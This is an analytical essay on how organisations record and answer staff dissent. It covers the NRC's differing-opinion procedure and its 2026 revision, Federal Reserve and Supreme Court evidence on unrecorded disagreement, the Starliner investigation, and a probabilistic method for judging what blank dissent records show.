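Under the NRC's 2023 directive, a differing professional opinion (DPO) must concern a position the agency has set out in a signed and dated document. Employees and contractors can file one, alone or as a group. The agency does not accept anonymous opinions under this procedure, but an employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file the opinion and pass questions back and forth.

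The form asks what will happen if the agency keeps its position. The objector also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, and can nominate people for the panel. The directive then gives each stage a target:

| Stage | Who is responsible | Target in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the case qualifies | Programme manager and director of the Office of Enforcement | 10 |
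| Try to settle it informally | Programme manager, with the objector and the deciding official | 10 |
| Choose the panel | Programme manager, with the director, the objector and the deciding official | 10 |
| Investigate and report | Panel, normally of three people | 75 |
| Decide | Head of the office or region where the position originated, or a deputy | 30 |

The targets add up to 135 business days, or a little over six months.

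One panel member normally comes from the objector's list. The chair normally comes from an office other than the one that will decide, and can't be the objector's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel and the objector agree on a summary of the issues. The panel then interviews whomever it needs to and may consult outside experts, such as those at national laboratories. Under the directive, panel members are to disregard the objector's qualifications and possible motives.

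The panel only advises. The head of the office that took the disputed position makes the decision and can reject the panel's conclusions, but must give reasons in writing. The panel's report stays in the file either way, so a decision that ignores a strong report will be awkward to defend on appeal.

Employees have 15 business days to appeal, but contractors can't appeal. The appeal goes to the executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. It must focus on technical flaws in the first decision and can't widen the dispute. The official who hears it doesn't need to appoint another panel. The target for completing the appeal is 77 business days, and the result is final.

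Filing a DPO does not suspend the agency's position. Objectors must still carry out assigned work that follows from a decision they think is wrong. However, under the directive, senior officials should act on any opinion that appears to point to an immediate danger to the public, and they need not wait six months for the panel.

When the case closes, the NRC puts the opinion, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal in one file and keeps it for 30 years. The objector can ask for publication, with or without their name, but the deciding official determines what to release.

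### Michael Peck and Diablo Canyon

For about five years, Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a plant with two reactors on the California coast. In 2008, while he was there, scientists identified a new earthquake fault, the Shoreline, close to the reactors. In 2011, the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reported its analysis of this and other nearby faults.

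PG&E compared the shaking these faults could cause with the shaking it had already studied for a larger offshore fault, the Hosgri, and concluded that the plant could withstand it. Peck objected to the comparison because PG&E had used less cautious methods for the Hosgri study than for the plant's original design earthquake, and he believed that its licence required it to meet the stricter test as well. He argued that PG&E had not shown that essential equipment would keep working in an earthquake, and that under the NRC's rules the reactors should shut down until it had. He did not claim to have shown that the reactors would fail.

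In January 2012 Peck filed a non-concurrence, arguing that the NRC should cite PG&E for a violation. The NRC did not adopt his view. In July 2013, after moving to an NRC training centre in Tennessee, he filed a DPO. A panel reviewed it, and in May 2014 the responsible office director decided against him. Peck appealed, and that August, while the appeal was open, the Associated Press obtained and reported the opinion. On 9 September Mark Satorius, then executive director for operations, rejected the appeal. The NRC held that the Hosgri study was a valid part of the plant's licensing basis and that there was no immediate safety problem. It then published the case file.

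Peck lost twice, but he got a written answer from people outside his chain of command, and outsiders could read both sides. The NRC took about 14 months over the DPO and the appeal, compared with about 11 months under the 2023 targets, including the time allowed for filing an appeal. Both reactors were free to operate throughout, so if Peck was right, the public was exposed to the risk for more than a year during the review.

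No damaging earthquake has occurred since then, but that is almost no evidence of who was right, because strong earthquakes near any one plant are rare and Peck's complaint was that proof was missing.

### The revision of March 2026

Congress prompted the revision with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors. The act told the NRC to consider updating its DPO process so that an objection's effect on decisions and schedules would be "commensurate with the safety significance of the differing opinion". In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 added pressure for faster work across the agency. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the order capped decisions on new reactors at 18 months and on licence renewals at 12, enforced by limits on the fees the NRC can recover.

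An objection can take up much of the time allowed for a review. Non-concurrences historically took 59 business days, according to Nuclear News. If all other work stopped during a non-concurrence, it would take up about a sixth of an 18-month review and almost a quarter of a 12-month one. The NRC now aims to finish non-concurrences in 11 to 15 business days. Its goal for differing professional opinions was 135 days, which it did not always meet, and is now 11 to 21 days.

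Nuclear News describes three changes behind these targets. A new screening tool ranks each objection by its safety significance, and the more significant ones get more resources. Staff check whether the agency has addressed the same issue before, and if it has, they do not repeat the work. The people assigned to an objection now work on nothing else until they finish, whereas before they fitted it around their normal duties.

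The NRC tried the new process on two non-concurrences and completed them in an average of 7.5 business days, about 87 per cent less than the old figure. The agency can therefore answer some objections quickly, but both cases may have been easy. Neither tested the DPO procedure, where the upper target of 21 days is less than a third of the time the panel alone used to have. The pilot figures also don't show whether the answers were right or whether they convinced the objectors.

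### Why a faster answer can be a better one

King told Nuclear News that nobody wants "to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important". People who know the agency from inside support his view in Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). The alliance promotes the commercial use of advanced reactors, so it has an interest in quicker licensing, but some participants in its interviews and workshops defended DPOs. A former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without them, and another participant shuddered to think what would happen if they did not exist.

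Participants complained about how the agency handled objections. Some thought DPOs dragged on because managers lacked the technical knowledge to overrule their staff. Others said that long exchanges over a document could end in "a subpar answer". They also noted that some objectors didn't expect to change the outcome and only wanted the agency to acknowledge and record their view.

Giving panel members time to concentrate is the most persuasive part of the revision. Suppose a panel member used to spend one day a week on a case for 75 business days. That is 15 days of work, which the same person could finish in three weeks with no other duties. The case would get the same amount of thought but be decided much sooner. This also helps objectors, because the longer a disputed position stands, the more people build their own work on it and the harder it becomes to reverse.

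### What the clock and the screen could cut off

A panel may need data from a plant, a new calculation or an expert from a laboratory, and working full time won't get it any of these sooner. The 2023 directive warned against a "schedule-driven process" and allowed extensions for complex cases. Peck's dispute involved earthquake engineering and decades of licensing history. A panel could perhaps have settled it in 21 business days if the right specialists had been free.

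Experienced engineers are increasingly hard to find at the NRC. Commissioner Bradley Crowell said at a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Assigning a senior engineer to an objection full time now takes that engineer away from licence reviews that have their own deadlines.

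A more basic problem with screening for safety significance is that many objectors dispute the agency's estimate of the risk. Suppose the NRC thinks a valve has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously in a year, and an engineer thinks the chance is one in a thousand. If the screener uses the agency's figure, the objection looks trivial and gets few people and little time, which makes it less likely that anyone will discover the figure is wrong. GAO later judged the NRC's risk estimate for Davis-Besse too low, but an objection to that estimate would have scored badly on any screen that relied on it.

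The screener could avoid this by asking how serious the problem would be if the objector were right. That question makes it easier for objectors to exaggerate, so the screener should also ask for a reason to take the claim seriously, such as a missing test or a calculation error. The objector should see the ranking and be able to challenge it before the agency assigns people to the case.

The check for repeated issues is not entirely new. The 2023 directive already excluded an issue that an individual had raised in an earlier DPO, unless there was significant new information. But it let an employee whose non-concurrence had failed raise the same point again as a DPO, as Peck had done. If the NRC now treats a non-concurrence as settling the issue, employees who object early, as the agency asks them to, will lose the chance to have a panel hear their case. Repetition can also be informative,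 so when three engineers independently raise the same problem in different years, the third should receive more than a copy of the first answer.

Deadlines would do less harm if a panel that missed one explained why instead of being forced to give a verdict. A panel that still needed a calculation on day 21 could say so, name the person doing it and give a new date. A senior official would then decide whether the disputed position should stay in force until the answer arrived.

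### Recording an objection or ruling on it

The NRC is unusual in promising to rule on dissents. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found that channels that resolve disagreements exist mostly where the disputes are technical. This makes sense, since a panel can investigate whether a valve will close but has no special authority on whether a war is worth fighting.

An employee with a policy objection often has nowhere to get a ruling. Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and broken rules. Michael Horowitz, who then chaired their council, said in 2018 that they "are not to settle policy disputes". Van Schooten and Schwellenbach found few public examples of any dissent channel changing a policy or prompting serious reconsideration. But some successes probably go unnoticed, because a manager who accepts an objection early may simply correct the draft.

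A duty to resolve dissents takes more time than a duty to record them, and it can give a weak answer too much authority. After a formal rejection, managers can tell the next person who raises the problem that the agency has dealt with it. A channel that only records the objection leaves the question open, but it also lets leaders read a warning about a faulty valve, thank the person who wrote it and do nothing, which is much worse for a technical hazard.

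An organisation can offer both a way to record an objection and a way to get a written answer, and the NRC's non-concurrence form comes close. If an employee does not request a written evaluation, the objection is still filed, and a supervisor and a senior executive must sign to confirm that they considered it. This suits people who only want their view on record, and it leaves more time to answer those who want a reply. It would work better if declining the evaluation did not also rule out publication.

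### Who reviews, what waits and who is protected

A reviewer needs to know the subject and to have had no part in the original decision, and a small organisation may have nobody who meets both conditions. The NRC compromises by putting independent people on the panel and leaving the decision with the responsible office. A stricter version would require somebody above that office to approve any rejection of the panel's advice. Letting the objector nominate one panel member takes little effort and makes it harder to claim that management picked a friendly panel. Contractors should have the same right of appeal as employees, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who employs the person making it.

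Whether a decision should wait for a dissent to be answered depends mainly on how easily the organisation can reverse it. A non-concurrence normally holds up the document, while a DPO leaves the position in force. Leaving it in force is reasonable if the agency can withdraw the position before it does harm. A launch can't be reversed, which is the weakness of NASA's "at risk" rule. Waiting can be dangerous too, for example if the disputed document orders a plant to repair a faulty pump. The reviewer should therefore compare the harm from a few weeks' delay with the harm from acting on a mistake.

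Protection from retaliation is the hardest of these to guarantee. The NRC's 2023 directive forbids reprisal by managers or colleagues, and forbids holding use of the procedure against anyone in a performance appraisal. Employees who think they have faced reprisal can go to the Inspector General, file a grievance or complain to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower cases. But a supervisor may still pursue a personnel action that is "unrelated" to the dissent, and it can be hard to tell whether a poor appraisal six months later is honest or retaliatory.

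The law may not protect objectors much from reprisal. The Office of Special Counsel told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that it was "untested" whether whistleblower statutes protect someone for using a dissent channel. The NRC's directive says that reprisal could support a complaint under a separate law on nuclear safety, but an employee could bring that complaint only after the reprisal. An organisation could act earlier by having someone from outside the objector's management line review each of the objector's appraisals, transfers and missed promotions for two years after a dissent. The reviewer could compare them with the objector's earlier record and with the treatment of colleagues who did similar work and signed.

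## Checking how much disagreement the record misses

The NRC can answer an engineer's objection, and protect her for raising it, only if she files it. To find out how many objections go unfiled, an auditor needs a second source that shows what the same people thought about the same decision at the time. Few organisations have one. The US Federal Reserve has one because its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes. The US Supreme Court has one for some periods because a few justices kept private notes of how their colleagues first voted.

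### What Federal Reserve officials said before they voted

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main US interest rate. Nineteen officials take part in its discussions, but only 12 vote at any one meeting. In the 1990s the chairman, Alan Greenspan, opened by proposing a rate and a "bias", a signal of which way the rate would probably move next. The others gave their views, and then the committee voted.

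Meade (2005) used transcripts of the meetings from 1989 to 1997 to count how often officials disagreed with Greenspan aloud, and compared this with how often they voted against him. The abstract of her article, *The FOMC*, put disagreement over the interest rate at about 30 per cent and official dissent at 7.5 per cent. Some people still cite that fourfold gap, but it is wrong. Two other researchers told her about an error, and she published new figures in *Revision to “The FOMC”*. Voting members had disagreed with the proposed rate in 11.8 per cent of the 728 views they expressed, which is only about 1.6 times the rate of official dissent.

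Even the corrected comparison is inexact, because officials cast a single vote on the rate and the bias together. Voting members disagreed with the proposed bias much more often than with the proposed rate, in 19.1 per cent of 641 views. They voiced about 86 disagreements over the rate and 122 over the bias, but cast only 55 dissenting votes. The number of views that disagreed with at least one part of the proposal was between 122, if everyone who disputed the rate also disputed the bias, and 208, if nobody disputed both. Such disagreement was therefore between 2.2 and 3.8 times as common as official dissent.

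The committee nearly always adopted Greenspan's proposal unmodified, so he seldom won over his critics by changing it. Meade suggests several other reasons why an official might argue for one policy and vote for another. The official may think a small difference isn't worth a dissent, or fear that many dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve. Some may want to support the chairman, who has to defend the decision before Congress. Others may have accepted this decision and speak up to influence the next one. An official could have any of these reasons without being afraid of anyone. An engineer who takes NASA's second option, to disagree but support the decision, may have similar motives.

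Officials without a vote disagreed with the proposed rate in 19.3 per cent of 477 views, more often than the voters did. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps people speak more freely when they don't have to vote afterwards. But the two groups also differ in makeup, because the Federal Reserve's governors in Washington always vote, so the non-voters all run regional banks. The vote count could not include about 92 disagreements over the rate because the people who voiced them had no vote. A safety board that counts only its members' votes likewise misses disagreement from contractors and junior engineers.

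Bank of England officials dissented in 17 per cent of their official votes over a period that began in mid-1998, more than twice the American figure. They may have thought a dissenting vote more normal, so the difference doesn't show that they disagreed with one another twice as much.

### How publication changed the discussion

The early transcripts are unusually candid. Officials knew they were being recorded, but thought staff destroyed the tapes after writing the minutes. In 1993 Congress pressed the Federal Reserve to publish full transcripts. Greenspan objected that members would stop offering "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions", even if publication came five years later. The Federal Reserve eventually agreed to publish, and the old tapes turned out to have survived.

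Meade and Stasavage used this accident in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) to compare what officials said when they believed their words were private with what they said once they expected the public to read them. After 1993, officials were less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal. The difference remained after adjusting for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's own inflation forecasts. Their 2004 working paper of the same title reported the effect for opinions on both the rate and the bias.

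The two researchers used votes as a check. The Federal Reserve published votes both before and after 1993, so the release of transcripts should have affected only the discussion. The researchers found no change in the votes, but they noticed more prepared statements and fewer interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks in the later meetings.

After 1993 officials were also less likely to disagree aloud and then vote in favour. The votes hadn't changed, so the gap between talk and votes must have narrowed because people voiced less disagreement. An auditor who looked only at that gap would mistakenly think the record had become more faithful. A small gap between the minutes and the final vote is therefore reassuring only if people speak freely in the meeting.

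The study has no comparison group, because the whole committee learned about the transcripts at once. Some members may have moved their arguments to private conversations before the meeting, in which case Greenspan still heard them. The study also covers the same committee and years as the figures Meade had to correct, so anyone relying on the size of the effect should first recalculate it from the corrected data. The direction of the effect is still plausible. The researchers explain that officials want to make the right decision but also to look competent, and a public record of a half-formed doubt can make an expert look foolish.

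A safety board can reduce this drawback by recording less of the conversation. If the minutes give each substantive objection in wording its author has approved, members can think aloud without having every false start written down. The board should still keep members' written first judgements, but restrict who may read them.

### The justices' private votes

After hearing a case, Supreme Court justices meet in private and take a first vote. One of them drafts an opinion, and the others may change sides until the court announces its decision.

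Scholars had thought for decades that nineteenth-century justices often hid their disagreements, but nobody had tested this systematically. Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001) did so in *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, using the docket books of Morrison Waite, chief justice from 1874 to 1888, which recorded the private votes. According to Meade, they found dissent in 40 per cent of cases at the private conference and 9 per cent in the official decisions. If every case that divided the court in public had also divided it in private, 31 of every 40 private splits disappeared before publication. Meade called this "very similar" to the gap at the Federal Reserve, but she later corrected her own figures.

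*The Supreme Court Opinion as Institutional Practice* found a comparable pattern under Chief Justice William Howard Taft in the 1920s. The court published 84 per cent of its opinions without dissent, although only about half its cases had been unanimous at conference.

| Body and period | Disagreement before the final vote | Disagreement in the official record | What one count represents |
|---|---|---|---|
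| Federal Reserve voters on the rate, 1989–97 | 11.8% | 7.5% (rate and bias together) | One member's position at one meeting |
| Federal Reserve voters on the bias, 1989–97 | 19.1% | 7.5% (rate and bias together) | One member's position at one meeting |
| Supreme Court under Waite, 1874–88 | 40% | 9% | One case |
| Supreme Court under Taft, 1921–28 terms | About 50% | 16% | One case or published opinion |

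A justice who changes sides may have read the draft opinion and found it convincing, so some of the missing disagreement was probably resolved. But the justices left plenty of evidence that they also signed opinions they thought were wrong. Sunstein (2014), in *Unanimity and Disagreement on the Supreme Court*, quotes John Marshall, chief justice in the early nineteenth century, saying his custom was to "acquiesce silently" when he differed from the court. His colleague William Johnson told Thomas Jefferson that after he published a disagreement, he heard nothing for the rest of the session but lectures on the indecency of judges attacking each other. Johnson concluded that he had to give way or lose all influence.

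In *Inside the Taft Court*, Cushman checked 117 major cases from the 1920s against surviving docket books. The most common change was for a justice who had dissented or declined to vote at conference to join the majority. Newcomers did this no more often than their senior colleagues, and James McReynolds, who was famous for his bad temper, did it most. The most argumentative member of a group may therefore be as likely as anyone else to sign a decision despite an objection.

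Cushman also describes a decision that survived although most of the court thought it was wrong. In 1923 the court struck down a minimum wage law for women. By 1925 five of the nine justices believed that ruling was a mistake, but four of the five stood by it because it was now precedent. A safety board can end up in the same position when it accepts a worn part because an earlier board accepted one. Each member may think the original approval was wrong and still regard the question as closed.

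### A new chief justice

The share of disagreement that reaches the record can change quickly. Sunstein reports that 8.4 per cent of the court's decisions from 1801 to 1940 had a dissent. The figure was 29 per cent in 1941, 52 per cent in 1943, and about 60 per cent for 1941 to 2013 overall.

Harlan Fiske Stone became chief justice in 1941. Taft had urged his colleagues to avoid dissents, but Stone thought a chief justice shouldn't talk anyone out of dissenting, and he often dissented himself. He allowed longer discussions at conference. The court also dropped a rule that had given justices only 24 hours to comment on a draft, which made it easier to turn comments into a dissent. Stone's court shows that people need time to write down why they disagree, though the NRC's new deadlines for answering objections are a different kind of limit.

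President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed most of the court by then, so the new justices might have dissented more under any chief justice. Sunstein tests this by following individual justices. Hugo Black wrote dissents in 2.4 per cent of cases in 1940, the last term before Stone took over, and in 8.2 per cent in 1942. Felix Frankfurter's rate rose from 1.2 to 8.2 per cent, and Frank Murphy's from zero to 6.8 per cent. The rate for William O. Douglas, who later became one of the most frequent dissenters in the court's history, hardly changed in those two years.

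These figures don't isolate Stone's influence, because the cases also changed each year. A 1925 law had given the court more control over which cases it heard, and a court that picks hard cases should disagree more, but the law had been in force for well over a decade before dissents jumped. Sunstein concludes that a chief justice who tolerated dissent was probably necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. If so, the same experts may record several times as many objections under one chair as under another, and an auditor's estimate may be useless once the chair changes.

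### Why the ratios don't transfer to a safety board

Private splits were more than four times as common as public ones on Waite's court, but we can't infer from this that a safety board with five recorded objections had more than twenty.

The Federal Reserve figures give the share of individual votes that were objections, while the Supreme Court figures give the share of decisions with at least one objection. If one member of a nine-person board objects to each of 100 decisions, the first measure is 11 per cent and the second is 100 per cent. Nobody should average the two sets of figures or ask which body was more candid without first converting them to the same measure.

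The studies also count only disagreement that somebody voiced or voted for in private. If an official disagreed with Greenspan but said nothing, neither the transcript nor the vote records the disagreement. The comparisons therefore understate how much disagreement disappears, which matters when estimating the recording rate. They also overstate the loss when people were persuaded between the discussion and the vote, because those people are counted as lost dissent although they no longer disagreed.

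The stakes and incentives differ too. Taft believed that it was often more important for the law to be certain than for the court to decide it a particular way. That is a respectable argument about contracts, since people can plan around almost any clear rule, but it makes no sense for a seal, which will leak or hold whatever the board agrees. The Federal Reserve can reverse a rate increase at a later meeting, but NASA can't take back a launch. Engineers therefore have better reasons to insist on an objection than a central banker who would have preferred a slightly higher rate.

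Safety analysts usually have less protection than justices, however, because a justice has the job for life and an analyst may be on a short contract. Weaker protection should make analysts record fewer of their objections, while more serious stakes should make them record more. A court's docket books can't show which effect is stronger at a particular safety agency, so the agency has to measure how much disagreement its own records miss.

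### The Starliner investigation

NASA launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule on 5 June 2024. The mission to the International Space Station was planned to last eight to 14 days, but several thrusters failed on the way. NASA and Boeing spent the summer testing thrusters in orbit and on the ground while they argued over how to bring the crew home. NASA decided to return the capsule empty, and it landed in September. The astronauts came back on another company's spacecraft the following March.

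NASA says that in February 2025 it asked an independent team to investigate the organisation's culture as well as the hardware. The team finished its report that November, and NASA published it with redactions in February 2026.

The much-quoted phrase "organizational silence" concerns the dispute over the return. In the passage Roberto (2026) reproduces on his blog, the investigators reported a perception that leaders of the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office responsible for the flight, had formed a position before hearing everyone. This perception discouraged people from speaking and working together. Some interviewees thought forceful people at NASA and Boeing presented the data too optimistically, and regarded this as lobbying. One said arguing the opposite case felt like "pushing a rock uphill".

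The leaders may have been open to persuasion, but people who think a decision is final have little reason to argue. Roger Boisjoly was in this position at the end of the Challenger teleconference.

The optimists presumably wanted to bring the crew home in Starliner, and NASA decided against it. The interviews suggest that the cautious side won despite how people ran the discussion, though someone who knew only the outcome might conclude that objections had reached the top easily. Willingness to disagree can evidently change within a summer, even on the same question, since the investigators also found that the discussion improved later in the mission, after changes in the Boeing team and a shared recognition that senior leaders should have done more to keep the arguments respectful.

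The evidence from before launch shows that NASA put people aboard Starliner with important technical questions unanswered, but it doesn't show that anyone objected to the launch and gave up. Starliner had already flown twice without a crew, and three thrusters had failed on the second flight. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that investigations of the earlier problems had often stopped before they reached the direct cause. Engineers had applied a fix or accepted the problem as an "unexplained anomaly", Aerospace America reported. NASA quotes Isaacman as saying that the agency's wish to have two crew capsules influenced engineering decisions "especially during and immediately after the mission", which again points mainly to the months after launch.

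NASA's announcement of the findings does not mention whether anyone filed a Formal Dissent over the launch or the return. The agency could find out by checking its centres' lists of formal dissents. If nobody filed one over the return, the procedure missed a dispute so bitter that interviewees described it months later. The reason could be innocent, since people whose argument has already reached senior leaders gain little from a form that would send it to them. If somebody did file, investigators should compare the date with the period of silence to see whether the procedure helped to end it.

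Interviews after a troubled flight can overstate earlier dissent, because everyone by then knew that the thrusters had failed and may have remembered their doubts as firmer than they were. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) admitted to staff that the agency's path had not reflected "NASA at its best", but he took over after the flight, so he was not criticising his own decisions. The investigators' account would be easier to assess if NASA had also polled the engineers in the summer of 2024, while they were still arguing.

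### Anonymous polls after a decision

The cheapest way for an organisation to collect such evidence is to send a short anonymous questionnaire to everyone whose work the decision depended on. It should go out within a few days, before anyone knows how the decision turned out, and ask:

- When the board decided, did you believe the decision should be different?
- Did you tell anyone involved in it?
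- Does the decision file contain your objection?
- If not, why not?

The last question matters most because the remedy depends on the answer. People who kept quiet because they feared for their careers need better protection, while collecting judgements before the meeting helps those who thought they were the only one who disagreed. Asking staff what they did on a specific recent occasion is more useful than a general survey of whether they would feel comfortable filing an objection, because people are poor judges of what they would do.

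Suppose an agency polls eight people after each of 25 decisions. It sends 200 questionnaires and gets 160 back. In 24 of them, the respondent reports a substantive objection, and in nine of those the respondent says the objection is in the file. The auditor finds the same nine in the 25 files, so about 38 per cent of the known objections reached the record. But if each of the 40 missing questionnaires represented another unrecorded objection, the true figure would be only 14 per cent. The people most afraid of their managers may also be the least likely to trust an anonymous form, so the auditor should publish the response rate with the result.

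Colleagues on a small board may recognise an objector even in an anonymous poll, so an outside auditor should pool the answers from several months before showing managers any totals. The form should also explain how to raise an urgent danger at once, since a quarterly summary could come too late for a warning about Friday's launch.

### Drafts, messages and minutes

An auditor can also look for objections that appear in earlier papers but not in the final file, much as Meade did with the transcripts. Two people should separately read the drafts, comments and meeting notes, mark every passage that argues for a different decision, and compare their lists before they open the minutes. If they often disagree about what counts as an objection, the definition needs revising. Meade's corrected figures are a good reason to have a second person check the counts too.

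When an objection disappears between the third draft and the fourth, the auditor should ask the person who raised it whether the team resolved it or someone just deleted it.

The auditor should choose decisions at random, including ones that turned out well. Auditing only failures would repeat the mistake of judging objections in general from the Challenger and Columbia disasters.

Staff who know that auditors search their chats will telephone instead, so reading messages can leave auditors with less evidence. The Federal Reserve's early transcripts were useful because officials didn't expect anyone to read them, and an organisation can't recreate that without deceiving its staff. It is safer to limit the audit to papers written for the decision, tell everyone in advance, and give the work to somebody outside the project who reports totals without names. This will miss some private doubts,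 but the anonymous poll may catch them.

### Exit interviews

People leaving an organization have less to fear from their managers, so they may describe objections they kept to themselves at the time. An interviewer should ask about particular decisions and dates. "Did you sign anything last year that you thought was wrong?" is a better question than "Was there a good safety culture?" because the answer can lead to a document that somebody else can check, rather than to general opinions.

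Leavers differ from typical employees. Some have a grievance, some want a reference, and engineers often move to a contractor that works for the same agency. Their memories may also be several years old. One departing engineer's story is a lead. If four engineers from different teams, interviewed separately, all describe the same manager telling people which doubts to leave out, the organisation has a problem, even if it can't calculate how many objections went unrecorded.

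The organisation should interview people who resign, people who transfer to another project, and contractors whose work has ended. Interviewing contractors is particularly important at the NRC, where they can't file a non-concurrence.

### Counting objections against decisions

A count of dissent records means little on its own, so the auditor should divide it by the number of decisions or by the number of people who had a chance to object.

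Small counts also vary by chance. If a regulator receives an average of 10 objections a year and they arrive independently, about one year in four will have fewer than 7 or more than 13. A fall from 12 to 8 therefore doesn't show whether staff have become more afraid to object. If filings rise clearly over several years now that the NRC answers objections faster, staff may trust the process more, or they may disagree more with what the agency is doing. An anonymous poll of staff in the same years would help show which.

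An auditor can learn more by comparing the same reviewers under different chairs, as Stone's arrival at the Supreme Court suggests. If the same five engineers object to one decision in 12 under one chair and one in 100 under the next, while the work stays much the same, the auditor should find out what the second chair does when somebody disagrees. Managers should not make the count a target, because a chair who gets credit for recording objections can easily collect a few harmless ones, and one who gets blamed for them can arrange to have none.

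## Calculating what silence and unanimity are worth

A reader with an estimate of the recording rate, r, can calculate how much a blank record should change their mind. The calculation covers two inferences, from a blank record to the members' agreement and from their agreement to safety. The inputs below are illustrative unless a source is named, so the results don't describe any real board, but they show which inputs matter most.

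### From a blank record to consensus

Suppose only one member of a board might have a substantive objection. Before opening the file, a reader puts the chance that the member objects at 40 per cent. One objection in four reaches the file (a recording rate of 0.25), which is close to the share of private splits that became public on Chief Justice Waite's Supreme Court.

Out of 100 such decisions, she has no objection to 60, and all 60 files are blank. She objects to the other 40, but only ten of her objections are recorded, so 30 more files are blank. She objected in 30 of the 90 cases with blank files, or 33 per cent. A blank file therefore lowers the chance that she objected only from 40 to 33 per cent. If r were 0.9, only four objections would go unrecorded, and she would have objected in four of the 64 cases with blank files, or 6 per cent.

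The likelihood ratio gives the same answer for any r. It is the number of times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The file is certain to be blank if she has no objection, and blank with probability 1 − r if she has one, so:

likelihood ratio in favour of "no objection" = 1 / (1 − r)

The reader multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. Here the odds of no objection start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. At r = 0.25 the ratio is 1.33, so the new odds are 2 to 1 and the chance that she objects is still one in three.

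| Recording rate r | Likelihood ratio of a blank record | Chance of an objection, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1.3% |

The starting figure matters as well. If r were 0.25, a reader who assumed that only 5 per cent of such decisions drew an objection would put the chance of one at 3.8 per cent after reading a blank file. Most of his confidence that nobody objected would come from his starting assumption, not from the file.

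A single value of r can also mislead, because people may record some kinds of objection more readily than others. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a grave objection, a 30 per cent chance of a mild one and a 60 per cent chance of none. If members record 90 per cent of grave objections and 25 per cent of mild ones, a blank record cuts the chance of a grave objection from 10 to about 1 per cent. If the two rates are swapped, a blank record raises that chance slightly, from 10 to 10.6 per cent, because it mostly rules out mild objections.

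### When several people might have objected

If k members object, and each objection has the same independent chance r of reaching the file, the chance that none does is (1 − r)^k. With r at 0.25 and five objectors, that chance is 0.75^5, or 0.24. A blank record is then 4.2 times as likely if nobody objects as if five people do. So even with a poor recording rate, a blank file seems to be fair evidence against widespread disagreement.

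This reasoning fails if all five members stay silent out of the same fear. Suppose a director frightens everybody on three decisions out of four and is away for the fourth, when everyone writes freely. The average recording rate is still 0.25, but the chance of a blank record is 75 per cent whether one member objects or 50 do, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1.33.

Most boards probably fall between these extremes. If r is 0.45 under one chair and 0.05 under another, and each chairs half the decisions, the average is again 0.25. With five objectors, the chance of a blank record is half of 0.55^5 plus half of 0.95^5, or 0.41. The likelihood ratio is 2.4, a little over half the value from the simple formula.

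An auditor can look for signs of shared fear in the files that contain dissent. If three people object to each decision and each independently has a probability r = 0.25 of recording their objection, about 73 per cent of the files with any dissent will contain exactly one objection. If most files instead contain either no objections or several, something probably discourages or encourages all the members at once. Some decisions attract more objections than others, which can produce the same pattern, so the auditor should compare decisions of similar difficulty.

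### Twenty blank files in a row

Twenty blank files in a row are stronger evidence than one, but they still only put a 95 per cent upper limit of about 14 per cent on the rate of recorded dissent. If a share q of decisions produces a recorded dissent, and the decisions are independent, the chance of 20 blank files is (1 − q)^20. This chance falls to 5 per cent when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. At any higher rate, a run of 20 blank files would happen less than one time in 20.

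The limit applies only to recorded dissent. Dividing it by r gives the limit on the share of decisions that drew an objection, assuming at most one objector per decision. That limit is about 15 per cent at r = 0.9 and 56 per cent at r = 0.25, so in the second case 20 blank files are compatible with an objection to more than half the decisions. At r = 0.25, the manager would need about 85 blank files to get the limit that 20 would give if every objection were recorded.

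Uncertainty about r makes this worse. The anonymous poll imagined earlier left r between 0.14 and 0.38. At 0.14, the 20 files are compatible with an objection to 99 per cent of the decisions. That figure is an upper limit. The files aren't evidence that members objected to most decisions, but they are too few and too poorly recorded to rule it out.

Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial reports a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, for samples of more than 30: if no event occurs among n patients, the upper limit on its rate is 3/n. Even for 20 files, it gives 15 per cent, close to the exact answer. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 90 per cent confidence, the limit for 20 blank files would be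 11 per cent.

Researchers are also wary of how the zeros came about. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says they should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects before calculating anything. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators' guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* left out studies that did not report on the side effect in question. An auditor could similarly count only the files that show somebody asked the members for objections.

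### From unanimity to safety

For the second inference, assume at first that all members say what they think. Each says "go" with probability 0.95 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is not. The 0.4 figure is high because a dangerous flaw can be hard to see. A member is therefore 0.95 / 0.4, or about 2.4, times as likely to say "go" if the system is safe as if it is unsafe.

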